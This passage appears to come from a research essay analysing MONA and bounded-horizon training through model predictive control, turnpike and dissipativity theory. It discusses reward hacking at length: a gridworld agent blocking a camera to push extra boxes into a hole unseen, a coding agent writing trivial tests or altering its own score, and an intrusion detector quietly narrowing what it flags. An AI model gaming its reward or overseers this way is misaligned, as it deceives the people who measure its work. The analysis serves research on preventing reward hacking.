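- The sum can lower the measured return by up to γᴺ[δ + (1 + γ)ε]/(1 − γ), because one more step in the window changes the planned total by at most γᴺ⁻¹[δ + (1 + γ)ε].
- The agent's intended return can be lower than its measured return by up to δ/(1 − γ).

Together they come to

2(δ + γᴺε) / (1 − γ)

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

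| Reward error δ | Bound | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | Endless window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Weighted average | 19 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | Sharper | 19 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Weighted average | 22 | 28.2 | 37.6 | 40 |
| 0.2 | Sharper | 22 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 4 |

With δ = 0.2, a one-step window is best by the weighted average, but the longest window is best by the sharper bound. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020) prove the closest published result in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound combines errors in the model, the stage cost and the terminal value, and there too, the stage-cost term doesn't grow with the window.

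A limit on the size of reward errors therefore gives no reason to prefer short windows, but a one-step window prevents the hack in the test-writing example. The bound doesn't capture this because δ has to cover the worst reward error in any state, which here occurs after the agent has written trivial tests. An agent with a one-step window and a sensible overseer never reaches that state, so the error does no harm. An agent with a two-step window goes there because of the error. The case for a short window has to depend on which states have wrong rewards and whether the agent would reach them without the incentive those rewards create.

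### When a medium window is best

A window of medium length can be best if the errors grow within the window. Suppose the reward for the k-th step after the current one can be wrong by δ_k. Extending the window from N to N + 1 steps replaces part of the terminal value with one more stage reward. This lowers the weighted-average bound as long as

δ_N < (1 − γ)ε

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the next reward is worth including if its error is below 0.1. If the error is zero at the current step and grows by 0.02 per step, the bound is 18 for N = 1, 14.7 for N = 5 and 24.3 for N = 20. The sharper bound doesn't apply here because it requires each reward to have the same error wherever it falls in the window.

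When a controller's model is imperfect, its errors grow as it plans further ahead. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of simple models for pushing objects, which assume that the object doesn't roll or slide away. With a faster object, the controller pushes too hard, keeps overcorrecting and eventually drives the object off the surface. In their bound, the terms for model error grow with the length of the window, while the term for error in the terminal value shrinks. They add that both errors are usually unknown in practice, so an engineer can't calculate the best window length.

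Training on recorded episodes doesn't have this problem, because the agent actually takes every step and nobody has to predict the rewards. But a longer window may let the agent coordinate more steps to reach states where the reward is less accurate. The errors in the reward would then grow with N too, and trainers would know even less about how fast they grow than an engineer knows about the errors in a model.

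### The agent picks the overrated states

An overseer whose ratings are typically off by 0.3 doesn't satisfy the bounds with ε = 0.3. The agent compares many possible end states and chooses one with a high rating, and the overseer is more likely to have overrated that state. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* warns that a one-step agent that chooses the highest total can accidentally exploit errors in the value function.

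Suppose an agent has four actions at each step, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all these states are equally good. The overseer's errors in rating the states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. With N = 1, the agent compares four end states, and the overseer overrates the chosen one by about 0.3 on average. With N = 5, the agent compares 1,024 end states, and the average overrating rises to about 1.0.

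Discounting only partly offsets this at short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the overrating adds 0.28 to the planned total for N = 1 and 0.58 for N = 5, but only about 0.26 for N = 20, because the discount eventually shrinks the error faster than the growing number of states increases it. The effect is also smaller when different plans lead to the same state. On an open grid where the agent moves one square at a time in four directions, five moves lead to only 36 squares, and the chosen one is overrated by about 0.6.

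Overrating an end state does no harm when all the end states are equally good. But if one is better than the others by 0.5, the agent chooses it about 75% of the time when there are four end states and about 7% of the time when there are 1,024, even though the overseer is equally accurate in both cases. In practice, a longer window usually includes more good states as well, and the rewards inside the window help to identify them, so this example is a worst case.

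Checking the overseer on a random sample of states would miss most of the error, because the typical error is 0.3 in such a sample but about 1.0 in the states the agent chooses. Trainers would learn more by checking the chosen states, especially those with unusually high ratings.

It also matters whether the errors repeat. If a person's rating of the same state varies by 0.3 from day to day, training over many episodes averages out most of the variation. A language-model overseer may overrate the same state every time, and training can then favor policies that reach it. Averaging several ratings of a state helps only if their errors differ. Lowering uncertain ratings can also reduce the problem.

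### Planning with learned values in simulation

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* introduced POLO, a method that plans over a window with an accurate model and learns its terminal value from experience. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to get up from lying on its back. The researchers used γ = 0.99 and a window of 64 steps of 0.008 seconds each, or about half a second. The value function learned from 12,000 steps, or 96 seconds of simulated time. In another task, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube to a target orientation that changed every 75 steps.

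POLO earned more reward than MPC without a terminal value at every window length tested. With a short window, plain MPC made the humanoid sit up quickly but never stand, because it couldn't find the longer sequence of movements needed to stand. The humanoid results are averages over only three trials, and they don't measure the effect of model errors because the model was accurate.

The researchers also removed all stage rewards and let the humanoid plan using only the learned value of the state 64 steps ahead. It still got up from the floor consistently. It did badly when it used the same value function to choose actions one step at a time. The researchers conclude that the learned values were useful but not accurate everywhere.

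This difference probably arises because a movement lasting 0.008 seconds hardly changes the humanoid's prospects, so small errors in the estimate can hide which movement is better. Over half a second, some plans leave the humanoid clearly higher than others. A longer window can therefore help even when it doesn't reduce the error, because it lets the agent compare states that differ more. Discounting can't explain the difference, since without stage rewards it shrinks the true value and the error by the same factor.

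In a further test, they changed the size of the humanoid's head after training, which made the learned values less accurate. A longer window reduced the damage, which is consistent with the lookahead bound.

POLO also deliberately overrates some states. It trains several value functions, six in the humanoid task, and gives a higher value to states where they disagree. The agent visits these states and uses what it finds there to improve the estimates. Under MONA, the same optimism would be dangerous, because visiting an overrated state wouldn't correct its rating.

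Later work suggests that POLO depends on having an accurate model. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (2023) describes a loose reconstruction of POLO with a learned model, made because no official code was available. Errors in the model corrupted the values that the reconstruction learned from, and its performance dropped sharply in a large maze. The reconstruction also differed from POLO in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence about POLO itself.

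Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to balance the two kinds of error by mixing windows of different lengths. Their method has a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary MPC and 0 relies entirely on the learned values. They start with a high λ and lower it as the learned values improve. On simulated tasks with deliberately wrong models, such as a cart and pole with the wrong masses, they report results comparable to MPC with a correct model. Cheng and colleagues raise their λ during training. The two schedules are consistent because Cheng and colleagues start from a fixed guess at the values, which the agent should rely on less over time.

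### Training with a truncated horizon

Sun and colleagues ran the experiments closest to bounded-horizon training. Their agents learned by reinforcement rather than planning with a model, and each action was credited only for the rewards over the next N steps and the change in estimated value over those steps. To get the estimates, the researchers trained an expert with a standard algorithm, recorded some of its runs and fitted a value function to the recordings. The agents had no direct access to the expert. The researchers repeated each experiment with 25 random seeds and tuned only N.

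On Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing up, agents with longer windows did much better than agents with N = 1. When the researchers shortened the episodes to 200 steps, so that an untrained agent rarely earned any reward, agents with windows of 50 and 100 steps did clearly better than both agents with N = 1 and agents trained in the ordinary way over the full horizon. On Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, agents with N = 1 did well on average, although some agents with longer windows did better.

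The four tasks with continuous movements, including a hopping robot and a swimming one, needed windows of about 20% to 30% of the full episode. Agents with N = 1 learned very little. Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates, since the expert's recordings may cover only a small part of the possible states. Full-length windows with the same estimates also did better than ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for shaping alone, so this result doesn't seem to hold in general.

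These results count against one-step training with an overseer who has seen only successful work. An agent still learning reaches many states that an expert would avoid, and the overseer's ratings of those states may be little better than guesses. But the rewards in these tasks were the intended ones, so the experiments could show the drawbacks of a short window but not its protection against reward hacking.

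The step counts don't carry over to language-model agents either. A single step in MONA can be a complete set of tests, which changes a task's prospects far more than 0.008 seconds of movement changes a humanoid's. An overseer with the same typical error could therefore guide a one-step agent well in the programming task and badly in the simulator. If trainers split the programming task into single words, the overseer would have to notice much smaller differences, and errors could accumulate over many more steps.

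## What happens at the end of the window

If a window has several steps, the value of the current action depends on what the agent does in the later ones. Three schemes use the same window objective but fill in those later steps differently:

- With a moving window, the agent plans all N steps, carries out only the first and then plans again. This is receding-horizon control.
- With fixed blocks, the agent plans N steps, carries out all of them and only then plans the next N.
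- A trained policy makes no plan. Trainers reinforce each action with the rewards from N steps that the agent actually took, so the later steps are whatever the policy currently does.

With N = 1 there are no later steps, so the three schemes are identical. With longer windows they can behave very differently, even if every reward is correct.

### Selling an asset

An asset pays 1 for every step the agent holds it. The agent can sell it once for 3.5, which replaces that step's payment, and earns nothing afterwards. The episode has 12 steps, with no discount and no terminal value. The agent does best by holding the asset for 11 steps and selling it on the last one, for a total of 14.5.

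Over a window of three steps, selling at once earns 3.5, holding throughout earns 3, and holding twice and then selling earns 5.5. The best plan ends with a sale. With a moving window, the agent carries out only the first step of this plan, which is to hold, and then makes the same plan again. It sells only at step 12, when one step is left, and earns the full 14.5.

With fixed blocks, the agent starts with the same plan but carries out all of it, so it sells at step 3 and earns 5.5. If it replanned after two steps instead, it would also earn 14.5, because the mistake is always in the plan's third step.

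The trained policy is harder to predict. We assume that it has no memory or clock and sells with the same probability p at every step, and we ignore the shorter windows near the end of the episode. Under these assumptions, neither always holding nor always selling is stable. If the policy always holds, holding earns 3 over the next three steps and selling earns 3.5, so training reinforces selling. If the policy always sells, holding for one more step earns 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, so training reinforces holding.

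For values of p in between, holding now earns on average

3 + 4p − 2.5p²

This equals 3.5 when p is about 0.14. Selling earns more when p is below that, so training raises p, and holding earns more when p is above it, so training lowers p. The policy therefore settles at a selling probability of about 0.14 per step and earns about 8.1 on average over the 12 steps.

| Window length N | Total with a moving window | Total with fixed blocks | Trained policy's chance of selling per step | Trained policy's average total |
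|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 0.14 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 12 |

With N = 4, holding throughout the window earns 4, which is more than the sale price, so the policy always holds. It earns 12 instead of 14.5 because it doesn't track time and so can't act differently on the last step.

The moving window isn't always the best of the three. In the earlier example of an overseer who adds the full value of the state after every step, the agent kept waiting with a moving window but would have scored at the third step with fixed blocks.

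### Rewards beyond the window

If the trained policy has a clock, it can learn a different choice for each step. We can work out these choices backward from the last step. At step 12 it sells, because selling earns 3.5 and holding earns 1. At steps 11 and 10 it holds, because the sale at step 12 is within the window. At step 9 the window covers only steps 9 to 11, when the policy would hold and earn 3, so it sells for 3.5 instead. By the same reasoning, it sells at steps 6 and 3 if it still has the asset.

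The agent therefore sells at step 3 and earns 5.5, the same as with fixed blocks, even though the episode isn't divided into blocks. If the episode had 13 steps, the selling steps would be 13, 10, 7, 4 and 1, so the agent would sell immediately and earn only 3.5.

A reward far beyond the window can change the agent's choice in the same way. If the sale price fell to 0.5 at step 12 only, the agent would sell at step 11 instead of step 12. The earlier sales would move to steps 8, 5 and 2, so the agent would sell at step 2 because of a price ten steps later. With a moving window, that price would not affect the agent's choices before step 10.

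Farquhar and colleagues say that M-step myopia, their version of bounded-horizon training, guarantees that rewards past the horizon have no influence, but they add that for M above 1, future rewards still have an indirect influence through the agent's later actions. The guarantee is correct for a moving window, where the later actions are chosen afresh for each window, and the warning is correct for a trained policy, where those actions come from the policy as it is. Their formula doesn't specify which case they mean.

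The asset example supports their view that this influence is hard to predict but probably relatively benign. Moving the end of the episode by one step cost the agent 2, which would be hard to foresee in a more complicated task. But while rewards beyond the window can change what the agent does, they don't give it a reason to pursue them. The agent at step 2 gains nothing by preparing for the price at step 12. A preparatory action that earns nothing within its own window gets no credit for a payoff beyond it, even if the later policy is certain to collect that payoff.

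### Foreseeing one's own choices

Economists have studied this problem in people who plan for the future and then change their minds. Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) examines cases where the plan that looks best today no longer looks best tomorrow. People who don't notice the conflict, whom later economists call naive, keep making plans and abandoning them. Those who notice it can bind themselves to today's plan, or choose only among plans that they will actually follow. Later economists call people who plan around their own later choices sophisticated.

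The agent with a moving window behaves like the naive planner, since it plans a sale at every step and keeps putting it off. Fixed blocks work like a binding commitment. The trained policy is closest to a sophisticated planner, because the returns that reinforce each action depend on what the policy actually does next. The policy doesn't need to reason about its future self to behave this way.

Sophistication doesn't help here. The naive agent earns 14.5 because it never reaches the part of its plan that is wrong. The policy with a clock correctly predicts that it would hold at steps 4 and 5, so it sells at step 3. It would hold at step 3 if it could count on selling at step 5, but at step 5 it would prefer to wait for step 6.

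Strotz also showed that the conflict disappears if the weight of later rewards shrinks by the same factor with every step of delay. The random-length window that Cheng and colleagues use has this property because it closes with the same probability after each step. With an average length of three steps, selling at once earns 3.5, while holding once and then selling earns 1 + ⅔ × 3.5, or about 3.3, so the agent plans to sell immediately and does so. With an average length above 3.5 steps, it plans to hold for as long as possible and follows that plan.

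A hard cut-off can make the agent's plans inconsistent when the window is longer than one step, a problem that a gradual discount avoids.

### Plans that stay on the motorway

Most of the stability results in the earlier sections assumed a stage cost that is zero at a target and grows with distance from it. The asset has no such target. Its stage cost is minus the money earned, which control theorists call an economic cost. A chemical plant, for example, might pay for energy and earn money from its product without anyone specifying its operating temperature. The controller then has to find the best steady state, meaning the state with the lowest stage cost among those in which the system can remain. For the asset, this means continuing to hold it.

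*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) surveys what happens when a controller optimizes economic costs over a finite window. In many such problems, the best plan moves to the best steady state, stays near it for most of the window and leaves it only near the end. This is called the turnpike property, after an American word for a motorway, because the best route for a long journey often joins the motorway, follows it most of the way and leaves it close to the destination. Ramsey and von Neumann observed the property in economic models in the 1920s and 1930s.

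More precisely, the property holds if, for any distance from the steady state and any bounded region of starting states, there is a limit on how many steps a best plan from that region spends farther away than that distance, and the limit doesn't depend on the window length. Doubling the window then adds almost all the new steps to the middle of the plan.

One of Grüne's examples is an investment model. A company with x invested receives 5x⁰·³⁴ at the next step, then decides how much to reinvest and how much to spend. Utility is the logarithm of the amount spent. In the best steady state, the company keeps about 2.23 invested, receives 6.57 and spends 4.34. But every finite plan ends with the company spending practically everything, because money left over at the end of the window adds nothing to the plan's total utility.

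With a moving window of three steps, the company never reaches the final step of its plan, where it would spend almost everything. It settles at an investment of about 1.97, slightly below the best level, and spends 4.33 per step. With fixed blocks of three steps, it does spend almost everything at the end of each block and has to rebuild from the minimum investment of 0.01, so it spends only about 2.7 per step on average.

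Grüne's other example also uses the runaway system, in which the next state is 2x + u, but the stage cost is now u² and x must now stay between −2 and 2. Only pushing adds to the cost, so the best place to remain is x = 0, where no push is necessary. Near the end of a plan, however, the controller can stop pushing and let the system drift to the limit.

With a moving window of five steps, the system settles about 0.19 from zero. The plan from there takes it through 0.19, 0.28, 0.51 and 1.01 to 2.00. The controller carries out only the first step, which leaves the system at 0.19, and then makes the same plan again. With a window of ten steps, the system settles about 0.006 from zero.

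A small distance can still lead to a large loss over a long run. At 0.19, the controller loses about 0.035 per step to a push that wouldn't be necessary at zero, or 3.5 over 100 steps. With the ten-step window, the total is about 0.003. Grüne explains that without a suitable terminal condition, this kind of loss can keep growing for as long as the system runs.

### Why leaving pays only at the end

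The usual way to prove the turnpike property is to show that a problem is strictly dissipative. This means that there is a function S of the state, called a storage function, that satisfies

ℓ(x, u) − ℓ∗ + S(x) − S(x⁺) ≥ d(x)

for every allowed state and action. Here ℓ∗ is the stage cost at the best steady state, and d(x) is zero at that state and grows with distance from it. (Control theorists usually write λ for the storage function, but here λ already describes the random-length window.) S must also have a lower limit.

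The left side is the extra cost of a step relative to staying at the steady state, adjusted for the change in S. For the asset, we can set S to 0 while the agent holds it and to −2.5 after the sale. Holding costs −1, the same as ℓ∗, so the left side is 0. Selling costs −3.5, which is 2.5 less than holding, but S falls by 2.5, so the left side is again 0 and selling has no advantage after the adjustment. Every later step without the asset costs 0 instead of −1, so the left side is 1.

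When we add the inequality up over a window, the values of S in the middle cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping:

total cost ≥ Nℓ∗ + Σ d(x_k) + S(x_N) − S(x₀)

If the system can reach the best steady state at a bounded cost, the best plan costs at most Nℓ∗ plus a constant. Because S is also bounded below, the sum of the d(x_k) stays below a constant, however long the window is. The plan is therefore far from the steady state for at most a fixed number of steps.

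The formula also shows why the departure comes at the end. If the plan leaves the steady state and returns, S ends where it began and the excursion only adds to the total cost. If the plan hasn't returned when the window closes, S(x_N) may be lower than at the steady state, which reduces the total cost. In the asset example, the agent gains the full 2.5 by selling at the last step of the window, but only 1.5 by selling one step earlier.

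Grüne notes that the argument also covers plans that are only nearly optimal. But the theory describes planned paths, and a policy trained on N-step returns doesn't follow such a plan. Most training environments also involve some randomness, and in 2021 Grüne described the link between strict dissipativity and turnpikes in random systems as largely unexplored.

### Correcting the departure

A terminal cost can remove the incentive to leave the best steady state near the end of the window. Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, explain roughly how large it has to be. If the terminal cost is zero at the best steady state, then at any other state it should be at least as large as the most a plan could reduce its running cost by going there instead of staying. Otherwise, a plan that ends elsewhere can have a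 lower total cost. They expect this condition to be necessary for stability but don't prove it for nonlinear systems.

For the asset, the saving is 2.5. If the terminal value of holding it is above 2.5, a plan to hold for all three steps earns more than 5.5, so the agent with fixed blocks no longer sells at the end of the earlier blocks. In the last block, holding has no further value because the episode ends with the window, so the agent sells at step 12 and earns the full 14.5.

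The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. After step 3, holding is really worth 11.5, from eight more payments and a sale, so an overseer could underrate it by almost 9 without causing an early sale. The overseer's more important task is to stop assigning this value when the episode ends. If holding still counted for more than 2.5 after step 12, the agent would never sell and would earn only 12.

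The trained policy needs a smaller terminal value. With N = 3, any terminal value above 0.5 makes holding better than selling, because three payments plus 0.5 equal the sale price. With a one-step window, the threshold is 2.5 in every scheme. An overseer's ratings could therefore work for a trained policy with a three-step window but fail if trainers shortened the window or divided the episode into blocks.

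Grüne and Zanon study the runaway system with a stage cost of u² and no limits on the state. Without a terminal cost, the optimal plan is never to push, so the state's distance from zero doubles at every step, however long the window is. The storage function has no lower bound, and the turnpike property fails. They show that adding a terminal cost of ax² stabilizes the system for any a above zero.

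The window still has to be long enough. With a = 0.1, the system settles only if N is at least 3, and with a = 0.01, only if N is at least 5. A weak penalty is enough in a long window because the system grows so fast that a small distance now would become a large one by the end.

A controller can get close to the best steady state without converging to it. In a nonlinear version of the system, a terminal cost of 2x² brought the controller near that state, and nearer with N = 5 than with N = 3. This terminal cost penalized distant states heavily enough, but its slope at the steady state was wrong, so ending the window a little to one side gave a slightly lower total cost. With a terminal cost that had the correct slope there, the system converged to the steady state with N = 3.

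An overseer could make the same kind of error by recognizing that deleting a test suite is bad but slightly overrating a small shortcut that leaves the tests in place. The ratings would keep the agent from abandoning good practice altogether, but its usual way of working could drift somewhat toward the shortcut. Lengthening the window may reduce this error, but only rating small differences correctly removes its cause.

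### Which scheme the implementations use

In the tabular version of MONA that Farquhar and colleagues used for Camera Dropbox, the agent runs M rounds of value iteration and then takes the best action from the last round. With three rounds, the value of the unsold asset is 3.5, then 4.5, then 5.5, and the best action in the last round is to hold. If the agent uses the last round's best action at every step, it has a moving window. To get fixed blocks, it would have to use the last round's best action at the first step, the middle round's at the second, and the first round's, which is to sell, at the third.

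Farquhar and colleagues describe M rounds of value iteration as equivalent to optimizing with M-step myopia. This is correct if the agent only plans the later steps, but not if the policy itself takes them, as in their remark about indirect influence. Their results for longer windows in Camera Dropbox therefore apply to agents that replan at every step. A policy trained on N-step returns might behave differently in the same gridworld, as it does in the asset example.

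The other version of MONA trains a neural network with policy gradients, a method that makes an action more likely when it leads to higher reward. After collecting episodes, the software cuts them into single-step sub-episodes, adds approval if the reward doesn't already include it, and trains as usual. No sub-episode contains a later action, so all three schemes give the same result and there is no indirect influence through later steps.

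The two-step language-model experiments couldn't have shown a difference either, because with two steps no window is longer than one step but shorter than the whole episode. For Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network, but they compared only one-step training with ordinary reinforcement learning. All the paper's results for windows between these extremes come from value iteration.

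Heath trained neural networks with a four-step window. His formula describes a trained policy with overlapping windows, one starting at every time t. But his software repacks the recorded episodes into sub-episodes of limited length. If it cuts them without overlap, the first action in a four-step sub-episode gets credit for four steps and the next ones for three, two and one, an average of 2.5 instead of four.

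This combines fixed blocks with a trained policy, because the blocks limit the credit while the policy itself chooses the later actions. In the asset example, a policy without a clock learns never to sell when it trains on overlapping four-step windows. When it trains on consecutive four-step blocks, it settles on a selling probability of about 0.25 per step, because the last action in each block gets credit only for its own reward. If the policy could tell where each block began, it would learn to hold for three steps and sell at the fourth.

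Sun and colleagues trained policies on N-step returns, whereas POLO used a moving window, so results from one method are weak evidence about how the other would behave with the same N.

Trainers can give every action credit for N steps by starting a new window at each recorded step instead of cutting the episode into pieces. To also exclude indirect influence, they can learn a separate value for each number of steps remaining, as value iteration does. In either case, the software has to treat the end of a window as final. Many reinforcement learning programs add a learned estimate of later rewards when they cut an episode short. If that estimate comes from the measured reward, it adds back the later rewards that the window was meant to exclude.

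## When the reward inside the window can be exploited

Control theorists prove that a controller performs well as measured by its own stage cost. In most plants the engineer wants this, because the stage cost accurately measures the electricity used or the distance from a target. A longer window or a better terminal cost then brings the controller closer to the right behavior. The comparison with training fails here, because trainers shorten the window when they suspect that the reward is wrong.

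Suppose the heating controller can also switch on a lamp next to the thermometer. The lamp uses hardly any electricity and makes the thermometer read 2 °C too high. The controller now uses the least electricity for a reading of 20 °C by keeping the house at 18 °C and leaving the lamp on. This behavior can meet every condition for stability, since the reading settles at 20 °C and the controller brings it back there if somebody opens the back door. If the lamp takes an hour to warm up, a controller that plans only one hour ahead may never use it, but one with a longer window will.

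The guarantees for training also cover only measured reward. If an overseer's ratings meet the decrease condition, the agent's total measured reward is guaranteed to be at least what the overseer predicted. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that their theorem about matching an expert concerns observed reward.

### The camera and the two boxes

Camera Dropbox, the gridworld from the earlier sections, clearly shows the difference between measured and intended reward. Farquhar and colleagues adapted it from a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong. In most of their experiments, it is a 4×4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points toward the hole. The episode ends when the camera records a box entering the hole, or after 50 steps.

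Once a box on the bottom row blocks the camera's view, the agent can push the other box into the hole unseen and then go back for the blocking box. The measured reward is 1 for each box. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each additional one. Every step carries a penalty of 0.01.

Each episode starts from a random position in which neither box is at the edge and the agent can get both into the hole. For example, the boxes might be side by side in the two middle squares of the third row, with the agent just above the right-hand box. If the agent moves one square at a time and can push only one box at a time, its shortest options are:

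| Behavior | Steps | Measured return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one box in, seen by the camera | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Block the camera and push both in | 11 | 1.89 | −0.11 |
| Never score | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

An agent that optimizes measured reward over the whole episode will choose the exploit from any starting position where it fits into 50 steps, because the second box adds 1 and the extra steps subtract less than 0.5. If the overseer rates this starting position at 0.95, the exploiting agent also satisfies the guarantee, since it earns 1.89. The combined error bound from earlier doesn't help, because the measured reward for the second box is wrong by 2, which is more than the whole task is worth.

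### From failure to exploitation

Exact approval here is the value function of the best policy for the intended reward. Farquhar and colleagues simulated less reliable overseers by adding Gaussian noise to this function. Then they varied the window from one step to the whole episode and recorded how often the agent failed, did the task as intended or exploited the camera.

With exact approval, only longer windows led to exploitation. With noisier approval, the agent often failed with short windows and needed a longer one to do the task, but even longer windows again led to exploitation.

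Counting the steps in the example explains these changes. The table is for an agent that receives approval once, at the end of the window, and replans after every step.

| Window length N | With exact approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Intended behavior | Succeeds only by luck |
| 5 to 8 | Intended behavior | Intended behavior |
| 9 or 10 | Depends on the route | Depends on the route |
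| 11 or more | Exploits the camera | Exploits the camera |

Without approval, an agent that looks four steps ahead can't see any reward from the start, so all its plans look equally good. At five steps it can see the reward for one box, and at 11 it can see the rewards for both. Exact approval removes the lower limit on the window because it guides the agent toward the hole from the first step, but it doesn't change the upper limit. Other starting positions have different limits, so across all of them the behavior changes gradually as the window grows.

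Farquhar and colleagues also tested agents without approval. These agents needed longer windows to do the task, but they avoided the exploit better than agents with very noisy approval did.

One reason noise does so much damage is that good and bad moves differ very little in value. In the example, the two best first moves lead to states worth 0.96, and the other two lead to states worth 0.94. The noise in that comparison had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is 45 times the difference. The agent then goes to whichever states the overseer happens to overrate, and in some of those a box is blocking the camera. Noise can therefore reward the first part of an exploit by accident, which is probably why very noisy approval was worse than none.

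Even with a lot of noise, some window length gave good performance without exploitation. But the researchers could find that length because they knew the intended reward and could recognize the exploit, and trainers with a real task may not be able to do this.

### Making the exploit harder

A larger grid lengthens both the proper route and the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents on larger grids needed longer windows for either, but the overall pattern was the same.

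They replaced the two solid boxes with four partly transparent ones to make only the exploit harder, so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer the window could be before agents began to exploit the camera. This version also allowed a worse exploit, pushing more than two boxes into the hole. Pushing in all four would earn 4 in measured reward and −2 in intended reward, before subtracting the penalty for each step.

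This is good evidence that the safe window depends on how many extra steps the exploit takes. But the researchers point out that trainers won't know how complicated the exploit is and will have to estimate conservatively. An estimate based on known exploits could easily be too high, because the agent may find a shorter one.

### The same contrast with neural networks

The results so far come from value iteration. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method), averaging ten runs each for one-step and ordinary training. The one-step agents received exact approval. Heath took the final rates from the data they released:

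| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Excluding the step penalty, the agent from ordinary training received about 1.91 per episode in measured reward but 0.08 in intended reward. The MONA agent received 1.00 in both. Anyone choosing between them by measured reward would pick the agent that nearly always exploits the camera.

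The contrast is large, but these figures are the original results, not an independent rerun. MONA also had a perfect overseer in these experiments, whereas a learned overseer would make mistakes.

### A 13-step exploit in a nine-step window

An exploit longer than N steps can still occur with a window of N steps, as it does from the starting position above.

Two proper routes from that position take five steps. On one, the agent pushes the right-hand box down to the bottom row, walks around it and pushes it left toward the hole. After four steps the box is next to the hole and blocking the camera, and one more push would finish the task. The agent can instead leave it there, push the other box into the hole from above and then return for the first, which takes nine steps.

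At the start, a nine-step window is too short to contain any exploit, so the agent plans to do the task properly. Two routes look equally good, and the agent's way of breaking ties decides which it takes. On one route, after four steps, the agent compares 0.99 for finishing the task with 1.91 for exploiting the camera, and chooses the exploit. The whole run takes 13 steps, although the agent never looks more than nine steps ahead. On the other route, the agent pushes the right-hand box against the edge of the grid. The box can then no longer reach the hole, so the agent finishes the task as intended.

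The overseer made no mistake, because the four steps were the right way to begin the task. They also happened to be most of the preparation for the exploit.

Even a one-step agent would exploit the camera if it got close enough. Suppose one box is already in the hole and the other is blocking the camera, one push from the hole. Pushing the second box in earns a measured reward of 1 immediately. If approval is the value of the next state, as in the proofs by Farquhar and colleagues, it doesn't include the intended penalty for that push. MONA avoids the exploit because exact approval leads the agent along a proper route that never reaches this position.

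An exploit can also build up over many windows without appearing in any plan. Heath's example is a system that detects network break-ins and learns to reduce false alarms by narrowing what it counts as an attack. Each adjustment is easy to defend, but together they make the system miss more and more attacks. If each adjustment hides 1% of the attacks the system still detects, then after 69 adjustments it misses half of those it originally detected. An overseer who looks only at false alarms will approve every adjustment, and one-step training will reinforce them all. Heath thinks MONA could limit this, but the overseer would have to judge each adjustment together with all the earlier ones.

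Filan (2025) raised a related objection while interviewing David Lindner, who worked on MONA, on his podcast AXRP. He imagined an AI that makes chemicals and by chance produces one that is slightly toxic and makes the overseer feel good. The overseer foresees being pleased with the result and approves of the chemical now. Training then favors chemicals that are a little more toxic each time, even though the agent plans only one step. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic, and Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in it. In Lindner's view, the later reward has leaked into the approval, which an approval signal has to avoid.

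### Stumbling on an exploit and searching for one

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble on the first part of a long exploit and then need fewer than N steps to complete it, so they don't claim to have proved that a short window rules out any class of reward hack. They argue that an agent that stumbles on an exploit is much less dangerous than one optimized to find it. They also argue that long exploits that look good but are bad are hard to find in the real world, and that a short-sighted agent is very unlikely to find and use one without planning.

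Lindner told Filan something similar. He accepted that the best possible policy under MONA might still exploit its reward over many steps, but he thought training was much less likely to produce such a policy. Preparation for an exploit usually looks strange, so an overseer will tend to rate it below ordinary work even without understanding what it is for.

A rough calculation supports this for exploits unrelated to the task. Suppose an exploit takes 11 particular moves, and the agent chooses at random among four moves at each step until the exploit's reward falls within its window. A one-step agent has to make the first ten moves by luck, which happens about once in a million attempts. An agent with an eight-step window needs only three lucky moves, which happens once in 64 attempts. The reply is therefore much stronger for one-step training than for longer windows.

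It is also weaker when the agent does most of the preparation in the course of useful work. In the nine-step example, the agent needed no unusual moves to get within reach of the exploit. A coding agent might have a good reason to get write access to a test server, and it may then be only one step away from changing its own score. Filan asked how hard such preparation is to find. The answer probably varies a great deal between tasks, and gridworld experiments can't settle the question for software.

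There is better evidence that one-step training doesn't reinforce an accidental advantage until it becomes a strategy. Published examples from the programming task show how this happens in outcome-based training. After 300 to 400 training steps, the agent trained on outcomes wrote slightly narrow tests for a function that capitalizes the first and last letters of each word. All its test inputs were single words or empty, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the agent trained on outcomes was repeating one trivial test ten times. Later rewards had probably turned a small advantage into a complete strategy, which they can't do under MONA.

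Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on an agent that already knew the exploit, starting training in Camera Dropbox from a neural network that always exploited the camera. The network unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behavior in about as many training steps as a new network needed. This shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit. They ran three trials, all with similar results, and showed the one with the highest measured reward. Choosing by measured reward would, if anything, favor a run that still exploited the camera. However, the approval was exact, so it favored the proper route at every step.

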